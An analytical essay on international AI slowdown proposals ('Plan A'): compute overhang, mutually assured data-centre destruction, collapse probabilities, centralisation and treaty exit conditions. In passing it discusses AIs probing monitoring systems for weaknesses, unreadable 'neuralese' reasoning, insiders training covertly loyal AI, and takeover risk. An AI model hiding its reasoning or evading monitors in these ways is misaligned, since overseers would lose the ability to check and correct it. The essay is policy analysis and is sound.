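Plan A doesn't recommend simply stopping for fifty years, mainly because its authors expect the agreement to collapse long before then. Alexander adds that a country might be training a dangerous model on the 1.5 per cent of chips that nobody found, and that better chips and algorithms might eventually make it possible to train one on a university-sized computer.

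While the ceiling is rising, the two governments try to make most progress come from additional chips rather than better algorithms, because inspectors can count and guard chips, whereas algorithms leak. Plentiful chips also let developers accept a "safety tax" by choosing a less efficient design because it is safer. For example, many current models write out their reasoning in words that people can check, but future models might reason more efficiently in "neuralese", strings of numbers that nobody can read. With enough chips, developers could avoid neuralese and still reach the same capability.

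### How a collapse could be 25 or 600 times faster

Tom Davidson raised the problem after reading a draft of Plan A and later wrote Forethought's critique, which rests on a short calculation. Under the plan, the world's computing power grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, or roughly 100-fold in total. It grows roughly 100-fold again by 2040, with one more year at that pace and six slower ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion would therefore be about 25 times as fast with 2033's computing power as with 2030's, and about 625 times as fast with 2040's, which Davidson rounds to 600.

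The results depend heavily on the rule linking chips to speed. Under Gan's square-root rule, a tenfold increase in chips makes research only about three times as fast. The table applies both rules to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030. Its first row replaces Plan A's growth in chips with the actual recent rate of 2.6-fold a year.

| When the deal collapses | Growth in computing power since 2030 | Length of the explosion, fivefold rule | Length of the explosion, square-root rule |
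|---|---|---|---|
| 2033, at the recent growth rate | 17.6× | 7 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 2033, under Plan A | 100× | 15 days | 5 weeks |
| 2040, under Plan A | 10,000× | 14 hours | 4 days |

The figure of 14 hours is hard to take literally. It comes from extrapolating a rule of thumb across four orders of magnitude, and some of the work, such as the steps of a training run, has to happen in order however many chips are available. But Davidson's argument doesn't depend on it, because five weeks would also be very little time for governments to notice a breach, agree on what it meant and act.

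The one-year starting length is also uncertain. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulated an explosion with a fixed stock of chips. Averaged over a year, AI progress could easily be more than three times as fast as it has been recently, and possibly more than ten times, but not 30 times without a major change in methods. At the lower end of that range, governments might have time to interrupt an explosion that began in 2030. They would be much less likely to interrupt one that began after a decade of chip production.

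The banned algorithms would speed up a breakout further, and there would be many more potential defectors. In the scenario, the United States has 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power before the deal, China has 8 per cent and everyone else has 12 per cent. By 2040 the shares are 35, 20 and 45 per cent. The total also grows 10,000-fold from 2030 to 2040, so a country with a thousandth of it in 2040 would have ten times what the whole world had in 2030.

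Forethought argues that all this would strengthen the temptation to defect first and make a race after a collapse more dangerous than if nobody had tried Plan A. How much more dangerous depends on what would have happened otherwise. If an explosion in 2030 would have been 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster would add little danger. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented any explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10 per cent, the deal could cause the explosion it was supposed to prevent.

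Plan A largely accepts this. One of its authors has written that the stockpiled chips could easily make a failed slowdown riskier than no slowdown.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A's remedy is to get rid of the extra chips if the deal fails. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would also work only while they kept receiving encrypted "continue" messages from the rival government. If China detected an American breach, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the data centres, and the United States could do the same if China broke the deal.

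Ideally, nobody would have to drop a bomb, because each country would rig its own data centres for demolition and destroy them as it withdrew, so that the rival could not capture them. The same co-author argues that more distant sites would be worse, because the two countries might fight over them, one might seize and hold them, or both might decide they were too much trouble to destroy.

Each country would also keep some chips in "cold storage", out of its rival's reach. These reserves would be much smaller than the main stock and proportional to each country's share of chips before the deal. They could include specialised chips that run only models with safer designs. If the deal collapsed, the world would return to roughly its old balance of computing power instead of starting from nothing.

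This would remove most of the hardware overhang but not the software overhang, because every country would still know the algorithms that companies had published during the deal. Davidson points out that a defector with working chip factories could soon replace its data centres, and one with enough robots could soon replace its factories. Plan A therefore puts both in special zones that the rival could destroy. By the late 2030s, destroying these zones would mean destroying most of the physical economy.

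Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, sees it as an advantage that any one of two to five powers could cause a worldwide "compute winter", but none could cut off only the countries it disliked. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this view in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

### Could the parties detect a breach and act in time?

If detection took several days, a fast explosion might already be over, or the defector might have copied its new weights and research elsewhere.

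Alexander expects the data centres' network connections to be so slow that copying a model's weights over them would take decades. At Plan A's cap of about a megabyte a second, copying would take that long only if the model were several hundred terabytes. A ten-terabyte model would take about four months. Both figures assume that the cap still works, but a government that had secretly defeated the monitoring equipment could probably defeat the cap too.

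Davidson worries that a defector could set millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. Training AIs everywhere to refuse such work is a possible safeguard, but the people who maintain the monitoring system also need to look for its weaknesses. Plan A is more optimistic about detection in the long run. In its scenario, lie detectors and better monitoring technology have made governments very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, though that would be little help in 2033.

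Even good monitoring might not settle whether a breach had happened. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the blogger 1a3orn compares the AI Futures Project's deterrent with the nuclear one. Radar stations can detect a missile launch, and each side knows the other can do so. The evidence of an intelligence explosion would instead be the opinions of experts, who are notorious for disagreeing.

Destroying the data centres could also take too long. A defector might disable the shutdown mechanism in advance, disrupt its rival's forces, or fly in troops to defend the data centres. Davidson suggests banning each country from having any military presence near its own data centres. Plan A's choice of locations already reduces this problem.

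Preventing a breakout gets harder once a third power reaches the frontier. Suppose Europe puts some data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States could not destroy all of Europe's computing power alone and would have to trust China to do its share. China and Europe could also break out together, and the United States could not stop them.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

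Davidson is most concerned that a government could destroy the defector's data centres but would choose not to. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops a country from attacking. Under Plan A, the same fear would tend to protect whoever broke the deal, because a country that punished the defector would lose its own data centres in return.

The injured country would have to weigh a certain and enormous economic loss against a danger that some of its advisers doubted. It might expect to do better by racing instead. Davidson notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to lift export controls on its chips, and expects vastly more pressure against a decision to destroy most of the economy. The defector could win if the injured country hesitated for a few days.

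The reserves make this worse for China, which would go from having a bit more than half as much computing power as the United States to having a tenth as much. A Chinese leader responding to an American breach would therefore have to accept a much weaker position against a rival that might already have copied its new models to safety. The United States would gain relative to China, so it might be tempted to invent a breach. 1a3orn imagines the reverse, with China triggering the destruction because its economy depends less on AI chips. Each government would have reason to fear that the other might use the mechanism for purposes unrelated to AI safety.

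The co-author replies that the losses should be small if the demolition works, because both sides would return to a balance they had agreed in advance. This is fairly persuasive for the first year or two, when the new data centres would still be a modest part of the economy. It is much less persuasive for the late 2030s, when only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work in the scenario and nearly everything depends on AI and robots. The threat would be hardest to carry out then, which is also when the stored-up chips would be most dangerous.

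Davidson suggests that, as the overhang grows, highly reliable AI systems should destroy the data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. A defector could then no longer count on its rival hesitating, but a false alarm might wreck both economies before anybody could intervene. Governments that disagreed about whether AI could be trusted would also have to let it make this decision.

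### Holding chips fixed instead

If the parties might not destroy the chips, they could avoid making them. Under Davidson's ban on new chips and factories, capability would rise slowly through better algorithms, which would make it easier to go slowly or stop.

The drawback is that developers would have less computing power for safety work. They might have to adopt neuralese early, when only weaker AIs could help them understand it. Davidson thinks developers will eventually have to learn to align systems that use neuralese, because otherwise it would remain a banned technique that a defector could use. On this view, Plan A mostly postpones the problem, although developers would have more capable AIs to help solve it by then.

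Developers could limit what covert projects gain from leaks by tightening security and favouring algorithms that work well only on very large clusters. They could also design their software and chips together, so that stolen software would run badly on anyone else's chips.

Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer, and suspects the AI Futures Project isn't either. The argument for starting with software is that governments could change course more easily. If neuralese proved too hard to align, they could allow more chip production, although new factories would take a while to build. If they started with chips and then discovered that they couldn't detect breaches reliably, they would have to persuade owners to destroy hugely valuable data centres. This argument holds only if governments can pace algorithms at all, which is far from certain.

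A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical case. An Indian company publishes a paper about training data that makes its model more pleasant to use. Academics notice that the model also seems smarter and that the paper omits some details. The American regulator has 200 staff and a backlog of other complaints, and by the time it makes progress with its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have copied the method. Nothing terrible has happened, so nobody wants a diplomatic fight. The commenter doubts that regulators working like this could slow algorithmic progress by more than half.

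That is a problem for Plan A, which relies on regulators to hold algorithms back while the number of chips grows. It is also a problem for Davidson's alternative, in which algorithms would be the main source of progress. But if regulators failed there, the faster algorithms would at least run on a fixed stock of chips.

Another commenter prefers a plan they call Plan A*, which would heavily restrict the supply of chips. They expect algorithms to keep improving under this plan and think it could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. They rank it among about five plans that can compete with Plan A.

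### Dismantling chip production

The commenter who invented the Indian case proposes destroying many chips, the factories that make them and the machines that equip those factories, and dispersing the engineers. If the deal then collapsed, it might take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train frontier models again, which would leave time to revive the agreement.

One of Plan A's authors called this "plausibly as good or better" than Plan A, but worried about covert projects. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips could be decisive in a world without data centres, though it would matter little in a world full of them. By 2040 a covert team might have made its algorithms 10 or 100 times as efficient and be a few years from automating AI research, while everyone else was still negotiating how to restart.

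The commenter replied that chips tend to fail after about five years of use and that a covert project would struggle to replace them. They also put the chance that spies would find such a project at over 70 per cent. Even a very capable hidden AI would need robots and factories before it could overpower anyone, and these would be conspicuous in a country that had given up advanced computing. Under Plan A, such an AI could try to take over existing robots and data centres.

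Dismantling production best protects against a sudden jump by many developers, because it removes the hardware they would need. But the world also gives up the AI labour that Plan A would use for alignment research. Another commenter objected that a slow restart is worth much less if nobody has made progress on safety in the meantime.

### Who decides what is too dangerous?

1a3orn argues that Plan A is an incomplete deal. The plan explains in detail how governments would see what every chip was doing and how they could destroy one another's data centres, but it has almost nothing on how they would decide which uses of the chips to allow.

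In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which lets a model pick up new skills while people are using it. American regulators want to ban this because nobody could fully test such a model before release, but Chinese regulators think it is fine. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and after they shout at and threaten each other, Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

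1a3orn argues that this leaves out the main thing an international agreement is supposed to provide, a procedure for settling disputes. The World Trade Organization, for example, has one so that the stronger country doesn't simply get its way. Without one, governments would have few options between complaining and destroying each other's data centres, and 1a3orn asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Such a procedure may be hard to add, because with only two members nobody can break a tie, and neither would happily give other countries the deciding vote.

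One of the authors replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. They think transparency and the threat of destruction would significantly improve on the status quo, even if governments had to improvise a response to each dispute. That may be true, but a deal that sends every serious disagreement to two national leaders has many chances to break down over ten years.

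The division of benefits could also cause trouble. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Davidson worries that if the deal collapsed and the parties raced without destroying their data centres, China would be in a much stronger position to win than it is today.

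### How likely is a breakdown?

One of Plan A's authors estimates that an international slowdown has about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or deteriorating significantly in its first ten years. Another estimates a chance of around 20 per cent that a covert project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the other parties to act. This other author considers breakdown the greater and more neglected risk, although a successful covert project would probably have slightly worse consequences.

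If the risk of breakdown were the same every year, a 50 per cent chance over ten years would mean about 7 per cent a year. The chance of a breakdown by 2033 would be about 19 per cent, and the other 31 percentage points would fall in later years, after computing power had grown a hundredfold. The estimate includes deals that merely deteriorate, for instance through weaker inspections, so the chance of an all-out race is lower than 50 per cent.

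The two percentages can't simply be added, because the discovery of a covert project could itself bring down the deal. They also refer to very different kinds of breakout. The median estimate is that a competent Chinese covert project could divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's computing power. The covert project in the scenario has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, when the world has about 200 million and uses half of them for AI research. With a two-hundredth of the research computing power, its progress would be about 14 times slower under Gan's square-root rule and 40 times slower under the fivefold rule. A year's work could therefore take more than a decade, even with some help from leaked algorithms. A government that openly seized its own declared data centres would not face this shortage of computing power, and Davidson expects that kind of breakout to be over within days.

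One reader questioned the long timetable for covert projects, arguing that every country would have AIs close to top-expert level by the mid-2030s, so a covert project would only need to get from there to superintelligence. The authors answer that it would still have far too few chips to do this quickly.

Neither estimate is based on a record of similar cases. Alexander cites the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, which lasted for decades, and the Iran deal, which barely lasted two years. A 50 per cent chance of failure in ten years is consistent with those examples, but so is 20 or 80 per cent. The covert-project figure relies more on modelling, which Timewell says Brendan Halstead led. But the model can't estimate how likely a government is to attempt such a project, and the team has studied possible American projects less closely than Chinese ones.

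The authors have good forecasting records. Mowshowitz notes, for example, that Ryan Greenblatt came second of 413 entrants in a 2025 contest on AI progress. These records are a reason to take their views on AI capabilities seriously, but a weaker reason to trust their estimates of how long a treaty would last, since nobody has been able to practise predicting that and learn from the results.

### What a scenario can't show

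*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* lists Davidson, 1a3orn and the AI researcher Richard Ngo among the scenario's constructive critics. Ngo calls its approach "selective optimism", because readers can't easily tell which events the authors expect and which they only hope for. The authors assume that the United States makes wise decisions and that other countries behave realistically, and they have published a guide to which parts of the scenario are hopes and which are predictions. But the deal's survival depends on American decisions as much as Chinese ones, so a scenario that assumes wise American decisions can't provide evidence that the deal would survive.

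A detailed scenario also needs many things to go right. A plan with ten independent steps, each 90 per cent likely to succeed, has only about a 35 per cent chance of all ten succeeding. Mowshowitz answers that any real future will contain unlikely events, and that a good plan leaves room to recover when a step fails. Nate Soares, who expects Plan A to fail as written, thinks attempting it might produce enough evidence of danger to persuade leaders to shut down development altogether.

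The scenario has been most useful for exposing practical problems. Because it specifies where the data centres are, critics could ask what happens to Europe's and who would dare to destroy China's. But in the main storyline the deal holds until 2040, so no leader has to decide whether to carry out the threat.

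## Comparing the risk of collapse with the benefits of fewer developers

A regime that might collapse can still be worth having if it reduces risk enough while it lasts. To judge this, a government would have to compare the risk with no regime, the risk under a regime that holds, and the risk after a collapse.

### Counting the attempts

Suppose *n* developers each make one critical attempt, and each attempt fails with probability *p*. Suppose also that the attempts are independent, so one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them succeed with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

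*1 − (1 − p)^n*

| Number of attempts | 5% risk each | 10% risk each | 50% risk each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 10% | 19% | 75% |
| 5 | 23% | 41% | 97% |
| 8 | 34% | 57% | 99.6% |

The risk in the formula depends on the number of attempts, and one developer can make several. A monopoly that made three attempts, each with a 10 per cent risk, would run a total risk of 27 per cent, unless the AI from its earlier successes made the later attempts safer.

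The risk also depends on who makes the attempt. If four developers each had a 5 per cent chance of failure and a fifth had 30 per cent, the five together would carry a 43 per cent risk. A monopoly would carry a 5 per cent risk if one of the careful developers ran it and 30 per cent if the careless one did.

People disagree about whether a single failure is enough for disaster, as the formula assumes. Replying to Davidson and Hadshar's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought), one reader compares each project to a draw from an urn of aligned and misaligned AIs. The reader thinks destroying humanity is easier than protecting it, so an aligned AI that arrived three months before a misaligned one wouldn't help much. Davidson answers that one good project could also save everyone, for example by finding a reliable alignment method or producing convincing experimental evidence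 that ordinary training makes AIs seek power.

If five attempts each have a 50 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97 per cent, the same as the chance that at least one fails. The outcome then depends on whether a success would protect people from a failure. Davidson thinks it would for the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI can design weapons capable of ending the world. Critical attempts would come in that later period, so the formula is probably the better guide to them. It may still overstate the danger. If a successful first attempt halved the chance that each later attempt ended in disaster, five attempts that would otherwise each have a 10 per cent chance of disaster would carry a total risk of 27 per cent instead of 41.

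### When attempts fail for the same reason

Developers use similar methods and much of the same data, so their attempts could share a flaw. If the only risk were a hidden flaw common to all attempts, five attempts would be no more dangerous than one. If each attempt instead had a 10 per cent risk, with only half of it from a shared flaw and the rest independent, five attempts would carry a total risk of about 28 per cent.

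Existing models tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions with known answers. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. The paper suggests three causes: overlapping training text, similar training on human feedback, and a shared transformer design. But some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an unexpected event surprises every forecaster.

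Programming tests offer evidence that doesn't depend on surprising events. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, with 12 models and 224 problems, in which a majority vote of five models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. This overlap may grow as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make similar mistakes.

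The size of the effect is uncertain. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, shows that conclusions about how alike models are can change drastically with the choice of baseline. Many models fail the same questions partly because those questions are hard, so researchers have to decide how much agreement to expect from difficulty alone.

Giving a wrong answer on a test is also very different from turning against a developer. But the same training methods shape both a model's knowledge and its aims, so alignment failures are unlikely to be fully independent. Consolidation therefore probably reduces risk by less than the simple formula implies. Shared flaws also weaken Davidson's argument, because a second project is less likely to succeed where the first has failed, and its models are less likely to detect the first project's mistakes.

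### Less racing and more time

A regime could also make each attempt safer. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) points out that OpenAI's charter expresses concern about a late race to AGI that leaves too little time for precautions. In the game-theory model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), rivals race no matter how bad the catastrophe would be. The winner and the loser would both suffer it, so its severity doesn't change how much better it is to go first than second.

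That is an extreme result. A company that knew its own haste added to the danger would have some reason to slow down, and Gan's model of competing companies allows for this. The risk of catastrophe in that model is still 53 per cent with two companies, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five. The increase comes entirely from racing, because Gan assumes the total risk at any given speed is the same however many companies there are. In the model, two companies take about 28 months to get from automated engineering to superhuman science, while four or five take less than 15.

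With three companies, a common speed limit reduces the risk from 75 to 6 per cent while keeping the companies separate. Governments might get most of the benefit of less racing without creating a monopoly. But the speed limit in this example causes a delay of more than four years. If a foreign rival limited the delay to 12 months, the best common limit would still leave a 47 per cent risk. The gain is also smaller if AI is less dangerous to begin with. When racing carries a 25 per cent risk, the speed limit lowers it to 4 per cent.

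Extra time helps only if safety research is productive. Gan calculates how much safety research would keep the danger below a ceiling of about 1 per cent a month. Without any safety research, the most advanced system would pose 57 times the danger the ceiling allows. If developers put all their chips into safety research, they would halve the danger every 2.9 months and get below the ceiling in about 17 months. In this scenario they have 30 months, 18 of development at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and if it were less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, developers could not meet the ceiling in time.

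Less racing could also make war less likely. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that a country might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. They also think AI would make the balance of power harder to judge, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. A regime that both countries trusted would reduce these dangers, but they could return if it seemed about to collapse.

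### The break-even chance of collapse

Call the risk of catastrophe *r0* without a regime, *r1* if the regime holds and *rc* if it collapses. If the chance of collapse is *q*, the overall risk of trying the regime is

*q × rc + (1 − q) × r1*

The regime breaks even when this equals *r0*. Rearranging gives *q × (rc − r1) = r0 − r1*, so the break-even chance of collapse is

*q = (r0 − r1) / (rc − r1)*

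The numerator is the reduction in risk from a regime that holds, and the denominator is the difference in risk between a regime that collapses and one that holds. If a collapse only returned the world to the risk it would have faced anyway, *rc* would equal *r0* and the break-even chance would be 100 per cent, so trying the regime could not increase the risk. The overhang objection is that *rc* is higher than *r0*.

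For a monopoly, *q* is the chance that it collapses before its critical attempt. The table shows three cases with assumed numbers. The eight attempts after a collapse match the eight developers that were within about eight months of the frontier in 2026.

| | No regime | Regime holds | Regime collapses | Break-even chance of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate danger | Five attempts at 10%: 41% | One at 10%: 10% | Eight at 15%: 73% | 49% |
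| High danger | Five at 50%: 97% | One at 50%: 50% | Eight at 60%: 99.9% | 94% |
| Safety research succeeds | Five at 10%: 41% | One at 5%: 5% | Eight at 5%: 34% | None, since even a collapse is safer |

In the moderate case, a collapse is worse than having no regime because there are more attempts and each is riskier. These two factors matter about equally. If only the number of attempts rose, from five to eight, the break-even chance of collapse would be 66 per cent. If only the risk per attempt rose, from 10 to 15 per cent, it would be 68 per cent.

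In the moderate case, the risks and benefits of a regime like Plan A are nearly equal. One of the plan's authors puts the chance of breakdown or serious deterioration within ten years at about 50 per cent, almost exactly the break-even figure. Because that estimate includes deterioration, which is less harmful than a full collapse, the moderate case slightly favours trying such a regime.

Shared flaws weaken the case for having fewer developers. If half of each attempt's risk came from a flaw common to all of them, the break-even chance in the moderate case would fall to 41 per cent. If all of it did, the break-even chance would be zero, because reducing the number of attempts would not reduce the risk.

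The result in the third case depends heavily on safety research done while the regime lasts. The table is based on research that halves the risk of each attempt, but a smaller reduction would be enough. Eight attempts are as safe as five at 10 per cent if the risk of each falls by just over a third, to about 6.4 per cent. If it falls further, the world is better off for having had the regime even if it collapses. The research would have to apply to the systems that developers build afterwards, and they would have to use it while racing. A collapse that made developers careless could cancel the gain.

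### Pessimists have less to lose

People who think AI is very dangerous should accept a much more fragile regime than people who think the danger is moderate. This is clearest if we assume that a collapse makes catastrophe certain. The break-even chance of collapse then falls from 49 to 34 per cent in the moderate case but stays at 94 per cent in the high-danger case. Forethought makes the same point about Plan A, saying that a faster intelligence explosion is a small drawback for anyone who is already very pessimistic about the default path.

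A pessimist may not want a monopoly, though. In the high-danger case, even a monopoly that lasts has a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues consider a halt the only acceptable way to address the risk of an AI takeover. Nobody makes a critical attempt during a moratorium, but somebody presumably will when it ends. A moratorium therefore lowers the eventual risk only if people have learned enough by then to make the attempts safer or to decide against them.

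The answer also depends on what would happen without a regime, which need not be an all-out race. In Gan's simulations of two countries, the risk of catastrophe is 80 per cent if they race and 7 per cent if they both pause for two years. The joint pause would therefore be worth trying if its chance of collapse were below 79 per cent, even if a collapse made catastrophe certain. Gan also considers a leading country that pauses alone to do safety research and resumes before its rival overtakes it. The risk is 29 per cent if it starts the pause at the best moment. Compared with that option, the joint pause is worth trying only if its chance of collapse is below 24 per cent, again assuming that a collapse makes catastrophe certain. A government that could manage a well-timed pause alone should therefore be more cautious about a fragile agreement.

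The 50 per cent breakdown estimate came from one Plan A author. Another estimates the chance of a "great future" at 95 per cent with a well-run ten-year slowdown that follows the plan, 50 per cent with a naive one and 20 per cent with no slowdown. The naive slowdown would cap computing power without exempting safety research, because regulators couldn't tell safety research from work on capabilities.

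The gap between 95 and 50 reflects this author's view that the length of a slowdown is a poor guide to its value. Five years might be worth more than ten years stuck at a low level of capability if researchers could study the right kind of AI, get help from capable AIs and use safer but less efficient designs. For example, safety research done before the transformer was invented might have been of little use afterwards.

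These estimates can go into the same formula if the first two refer to slowdowns that last the full ten years, as they appear to. If a collapse left no chance of a great future, the well-run slowdown would still be worth trying as long as its chance of collapse was below 79 per cent, and the naive one as long as its chance was below 60 per cent. At a 50 per cent chance of collapse, the well-run slowdown would offer a 47.5 per cent chance of a great future and the naive one 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent with no slowdown, so the naive version has little margin for error. The author thinks the naive version is probably better than nothing but could do harm, because it might use up political support and a country's lead while chips accumulate.

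These figures are one person's guesses, and the 95 per cent is for a plan that person helped write. A reader who put that figure at 60 per cent would get a break-even chance of 67 per cent instead of 79, and would still favour trying.

### Costs that remain if the regime holds

The calculation so far includes only catastrophes caused by AI itself. A monopoly that did not collapse and built safe AI could still do great harm by giving too much power to whoever controlled it. For this reason, Forethought's best guess is that merging the Western AGI projects would be bad on balance, although it considers the question very unclear. It says no one should be very confident that centralisation would be good.

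Forethought expects a single project to concentrate power, partly because no competitor would have the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. The project could also keep its best systems for itself, since it wouldn't need to sell them to keep up with rivals. It would work more closely with the government than several companies could, because there is only one president to deal with. This would make a coup easier, especially if a few insiders secretly trained the AI to be loyal to them. If AI then produced explosive growth, the coup could lead to a permanent dictatorship.

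How much this drawback matters depends on how dangerous the AI is. Davidson and Hadshar put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10 per cent. If five independent attempts together carried a 10 per cent risk, each would carry about 2 per cent, and moving to a single attempt would remove only 8 percentage points. For someone who considered permanent dictatorship and catastrophe from misalignment equally bad, an increase of 8 percentage points in the chance of dictatorship would cancel that benefit. The increase would have to be 34 percentage points in the moderate case above, and 94 in the high-danger case.

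One reader who replied to the essay makes a similar point without numbers, arguing that concentrated human power matters only if humans keep control, so anyone who expects an AI takeover should care more about the quality of the project that finishes first than about the number of projects. Hadshar responds that centralisation might not help even then, because it could provoke China into racing harder. She also thinks some human dictatorships could be worse than extinction.

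Other readers stress that a single project is easier to stop. Fewer people would have to agree to a pause, and researchers who saw signs of deception in a model could investigate before going further. Forethought worries that a project founded to beat China would find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment, even with a larger lead. A project founded to make AI safe might behave differently, but Hadshar thinks a project is much less likely to be founded for that reason.

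Supporters and critics also disagree about whether centralisation would slow progress. One reader expects a massive slowdown and cites nuclear fusion, where government money went mainly to one reactor design for about half a century. Another blames fusion's slow progress on materials and electronics that didn't yet exist. If the first reader is right about AI, the delay would give researchers more time, but Davidson would rather have a competent project that deliberately prioritised safety than one that was slow because it was badly run.

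The case for one project is stronger if it includes China, because nobody can regulate a race between the United States and China the way a government can regulate a race between its own companies. Davidson and Hadshar accept this argument but think the two countries are very unlikely to agree to a joint project. It is uncertain whether a single project would be harder to steal from, with or without China.

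Some designs would give a single project less power. It could be limited to pre-training and safety tests, while at least half a dozen companies adapted its models and sold access to them. Or several companies could keep training their own models but need a central body's approval before building a much more capable one. Forethought doubts that such limits would be as reliable as competition, since a government can reverse a policy and a very powerful project might ignore it. It also thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters much more than the choice between one project and several.

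A moratorium largely avoids concentrated power, because nobody is allowed to build the stronger AI that a dictator would want. Its main drawback is that everyone has to wait for AI's benefits. Even a much milder slowdown can greatly reduce those benefits at first. In Gan's scenario, a developer that spends a year on safety research before resuming development provides no services to customers for the first two years. Over five years, customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would otherwise have received. One reader of Forethought's essay thinks people can easily wait a few more years. The reply is that the wait matters less than the imbalance of power between those who have advanced AI and those who don't, which a moratorium would create only if somebody cheated.

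Davidson later became more worried about racing, but still thought two projects were probably better than either one or six. The formula partly supports this compromise. At a 10 per cent risk per attempt, going from five attempts to two lowers the total risk from 41 to 19 per cent. That is about 70 per cent of the reduction from going to a single attempt, and each project would still have a competitor able to expose its misconduct. At 50 per cent per attempt, going to two achieves less than half of the reduction from going to one, so a pessimist has more reason to insist on one project or none.

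## Proposals for ending a regime safely

The break-even calculation assumes that a regime either holds or collapses. Most supporters hope for a third outcome, in which the parties deliberately lift the limits because they have come to think AI is safe enough to develop. The parties would agree on when to begin, loosen the limits in an agreed order and keep inspectors in place throughout. If the regime collapses instead, one party or no one will have chosen the timing, and the limits and inspections are likely to fail together.

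If a treaty's fixed term runs out before the parties have settled what should follow, every limit disappears at once, much as it would in a collapse, even though the treaty ended on schedule.

Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, separates relaxation conditions, which raise a limit when the parties meet them, from termination conditions, which end the agreement for good. A well-designed agreement should make it more likely that the parties stop because they have achieved their purpose, rather than because one of them withdrew first.

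### How earlier treaties handle their own end

Finke examined eight agreements: five on nuclear weapons, biological weapons or missile defence; the Washington Naval Treaty; the Paris Agreement on climate change; and the agreements that protect the ozone layer. None has criteria for ending the agreement once its purpose has been met. Their clauses on ending mostly cover a country that wants to leave before then.

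A country must give three months' notice to leave the Biological Weapons Convention and a year's notice to leave the Paris Agreement, while the naval treaty required two years. Several weapons treaties let a country withdraw if it judges for itself that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under such a clause. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, changed its mind before the notice ran out, and withdrew again in 2003, though many members still don't recognise that it has left.

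Parties to an agreement limiting AI give up some of the technology's benefits every year, so they will want to know what conditions would restore those benefits. A ban on biological weapons can do without such conditions, because hardly anyone expects to want the weapons back. Finke reports that some people see the lack of agreement on when AI limits would end as an obstacle to any deal.

If a treaty has no clause on ending, general treaty law applies. The parties can end the treaty if they all consent. A party can also try to leave because of a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw. Finke gives the plausible example of a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have.

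### Seven possible conditions

Finke judges possible conditions by four tests. **Accuracy** means that a condition is met only when the danger has really fallen, even though companies will try to satisfy it on paper and opponents of AI may try to keep the limits regardless. **Verifiability** means that everyone can tell whether the parties have met it. **Sovereignty** means that governments keep a plausible way out if they change their minds, because those that feel trapped are more likely to cheat. **Precedent** means that similar conditions have worked before.

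| Condition for lifting the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
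| Parties specify the conditions later | Not scored | Not scored | High | Medium |

Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Less worried governments would care more about keeping their freedom to leave.

Only progress in preparedness scores high for accuracy. The term covers everything that reduces the risk, from alignment research to defences against cyberattacks and plans for mass unemployment. It is hard to decide when there has been enough progress. A council of experts could estimate the chance of catastrophe over the next 25 years with and without the agreement, but it might be more or less cautious than the governments, which would be reluctant to let it bind them. The parties could instead ask the council to judge whether a narrower requirement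 has been met, such as a mathematical proof that an AI cannot produce certain outputs, or a model whose answers researchers can explain completely using concepts they understand.

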